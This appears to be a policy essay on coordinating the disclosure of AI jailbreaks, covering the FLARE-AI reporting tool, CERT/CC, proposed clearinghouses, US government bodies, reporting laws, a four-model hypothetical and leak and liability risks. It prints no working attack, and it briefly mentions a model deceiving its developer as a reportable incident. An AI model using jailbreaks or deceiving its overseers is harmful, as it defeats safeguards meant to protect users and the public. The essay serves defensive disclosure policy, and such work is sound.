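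The proposed process starts with a standard report. The finder names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the finder should also state how often the bad answers appear. That would remove much of the recipient's guesswork about whether a jailbreak works on every try or one in a hundred.

The report goes to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which passes it to everyone who might need to act, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the Center sets a publication date and handles requests for more time. Developers promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules and let them report anonymously.

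FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration in July 2026, is a first piece of this system. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their survey of 12 existing reporting systems shows why a common form would help. The forms range from 7 fields to 53, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients say they need this to decide what to handle first. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

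The finder of a flaw first tells FLARE-AI whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI doesn't accept such material, because even possessing it as evidence may be a crime. Later questions depend on these answers, and only six fields are compulsory. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients for the finder to choose from.

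One place to report a jailbreak is VINCE, the web platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a public notice.

FLARE-AI makes reporting easier but doesn't settle who grades a jailbreak, who pays the finder or what happens when a developer does nothing. At launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

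Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would also grade each jailbreak by a standard rubric, with outside specialists checking the answers, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

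They would also check every submitter's identity, whereas FLARE-AI accepts anonymous reports. Identity checks make sense before paying people or giving them access to sensitive material, but less sense before accepting a report, because someone with a working jailbreak can do harm with it whether or not the clearinghouse knows who they are. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and check identity only at those later stages.

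Money from developers could also make the clearinghouse reluctant to embarrass them. A fixed annual fee, which a company couldn't reduce after a bad grade, would limit this pressure, though companies could still threaten to leave.

### Governments

CNAS proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on models from across the industry. The two agencies would then rate each attack's severity, inform other agencies and authorise publication in a way that limits the risk. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage.

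This would fix what went wrong in June, when officials had to judge a disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without an established way to test it. But the agencies would decide what the public learns. The NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into computer systems, so it might see some value in keeping a jailbreak of a foreign model secret. Requiring the agencies to tell affected developers within a few days, whether or not they publish the jailbreak, would reduce this conflict.

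#### Does the US clearinghouse take jailbreaks?

The government already has a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, but not for flaws in an AI model's safeguards. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury and other agencies to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) announced its launch in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to the order, it coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, validates them and helps distribute patches. Neither the order nor the announcement mentions jailbreaks.

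The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps run Gold Eagle, has made a similar distinction before. Its playbook for sharing information about AI security excludes AI safety topics, such as risks to human life and health (CISA, 2025).

A jailbreak report could still reach some of the same people. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle sends selected reports to VINCE, which also receives reports from FLARE-AI. Anthropic has promised to join Gold Eagle and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but it doesn't say that it will send those notifications through Gold Eagle.

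The government could extend Gold Eagle to jailbreaks, but it would need clearer rules and staff who can test models. In late July, K&L Gates noted that the administration hadn't explained how it would protect confidential reports or set priorities. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought officials had overstated what Gold Eagle could do, though it might help organisations decide what to patch first. In October the president announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, but neither it nor Gold Eagle specifies where researchers should send jailbreaks. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the new body.

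#### Do developers have to report jailbreaks by law?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident listed in the law involve actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. None of them covers a jailbreak that a researcher has found but nobody has misused.

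The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a comparable rule. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. This duty also mainly begins after an incident, so it doesn't clearly cover an unused jailbreak.

A European technical standard, ETSI EN 304 223, comes closer. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* says that under the standard, organisations should engage with outside reports of AI vulnerabilities and plan for models that are hard to update. HackerOne sells disclosure programmes, so it has an interest in reading the standard broadly.

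Legislators could close the gap by making developers report confirmed universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects, even if they have caused no harm. A regulator would then learn about a weakness before an attack. But a developer could avoid the duty by never confirming anything, so the reporting deadline would have to run from when the developer is first told about the jailbreak.

#### Could a report lead to another shutdown?

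A developer may hesitate to tell the government about a jailbreak if the result could be another order like the one against Fable 5. CNAS's list of possible responses includes cutting off public access. The June executive order says its section on advanced models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days after the president signed it, officials used separate export control powers against Fable 5. A company that fears such an order has a reason to search less thoroughly for jailbreaks or to fix them without telling anyone.

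CNAS can reply that the shutdown happened because there was no standing process. Under its proposal, government testers would first have tried the technique on other models. If they had found that many weaker models gave the same results, as Anthropic later found, an emergency order would have been much harder to justify.

This is a good answer for jailbreaks that turn out to be minor. A developer with a severe one would still have reason to fear government action, but that action may be justified. Officials could help by saying in advance which findings lead to which response, and by giving developers a fixed time to repair flaws they report themselves.

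### One jailbreak, four models

A hypothetical case shows where a clearinghouse would run into trouble. A researcher finds a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks that works on hosted models from companies A, B and C and on an open-weight model from company D. The researcher sends one report to an independent clearinghouse, which allows 60 days before publication.

Confirming the report may cause the first delay. The staff have to send harmful requests to all four models, and the three hosting companies may ban their accounts unless they have permission. The staff also need experts to read the answers. If eight serious reports arrive each week and the staff can confirm five, 60 reports are waiting after 20 weeks. A new report then waits 12 weeks, so the 60 days run out before anyone tests it. Software already has this problem. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which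 assigns CVE numbers, said that AI had increased the number of reports and with it the work of sorting and validating them.

The clearinghouse could save time by first testing the reports that describe a universal jailbreak and include success rates. This is better than forwarding reports before confirming them, which would leave developers to sort the real ones from the mistaken ones.

Suppose the staff confirm this one within a week and notify all four companies. By day 60, the position is as follows.

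| Company | Response | What attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Blocks the technique on day 20 | Perhaps some variants |
| B | Blocks the technique on day 50 | Perhaps some variants |
| C | Replies that jailbreaks are outside its disclosure programme | The original attack |
| D | Releases a more resistant version | The original attack, on every older copy |

If the clearinghouse waits until every model is safe, it will never publish, because older copies of D, the open-weight model, will remain vulnerable. If it publishes the working attack on day 60, people can use it against C and D. Leaving D out of the case only partly solves the problem, because the three hosted developers may not all finish their fixes in time. If each has an independent 80% chance of a fix within 60 days, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%. With 12 developers, it is about 7%.

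A fixed deadline works better if it applies to announcing the failure rather than releasing the working attack. On day 60 the clearinghouse could publish the type of attack, the success rates, how long each company took and that C hadn't acted. This would put pressure on C without releasing the prompt, though it would also tell attackers which model to try. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's limit on confidentiality and Transluce's exception for dangerous details would both allow this.

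D's customers are still a problem because each would need a working example to train its own filter, and D has no complete list of its customers. A site that distributes the model could pass on a general warning, but sending a working example to thousands of unknown users would be almost the same as publishing it.

### A store of working attacks

A clearinghouse that holds jailbreaks until developers fix them is an obvious target for thieves. The number of live attacks it holds is roughly the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one stays. If three arrived each week and each stayed for 60 days, it would hold about 26 at any time. Attacks on open-weight models never expire, so if a third of the reports concerned such models, another 52 would build up each year.

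Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger, and FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. The finder can produce one without sending it anywhere. But whoever receives a report still has to keep it while working on a fix, so the attacks sit in many places rather than one. If each of 12 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking a given attack, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

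Storing reported jailbreaks in one well-guarded clearinghouse might be safer than leaving them in a dozen ordinary inboxes, although a single theft would expose far more attacks. The clearinghouse could reduce both risks by sending the full attack only to affected developers and a description to everyone else. It could also delete the working prompt once those developers have what they need.

Some finders may not trust whoever runs the store. CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre sponsored by the US Department of War. K&L Gates points out that such centres must be objective and free of conflicts of interest, which makes them suitable for holding companies' secrets. They must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. A Chinese developer, or a researcher who reports a jailbreak of a Chinese model, might reasonably hesitate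 to send CERT/CC the details.

### Records and liability

A clearinghouse would also create dated proof that a developer knew about a jailbreak. This could add to the fear of lawsuits that may already keep some companies silent. Developers take the risk of liability seriously. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, but withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start.

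The record can also help a company that fixed the jailbreak in ten days show that it acted responsibly. Once an independent body has a copy of the email, a developer gains nothing by ignoring it. A clearinghouse therefore does more to prevent silence than any promise from developers.

Existing US law gives companies only partial protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can protect them from liability for sharing information about cyber threats and exempt that information from public records requests. K&L Gates warns that this protection is conditional and that a report sent through a university's platform may not qualify. Information about a jailbreak for biological weapons probably doesn't count as information about a cyber threat. Congress let the law lapse in September 2025 and then renewed it for short periods, most recently through September 30, 2026, according to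 *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

Researchers have little legal protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer crime charges over good-faith security research. K&L Gates notes that this is only a policy, which any administration can change, and that it doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting.

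Legislators could protect reporting without excusing what a company does afterwards. Under such a rule, a court couldn't treat receiving a report as evidence of fault, but it could still consider that the developer knew about a confirmed universal jailbreak for months and did nothing. Developers would then have less reason to avoid reports, and victims could still sue if a developer failed to act on one.
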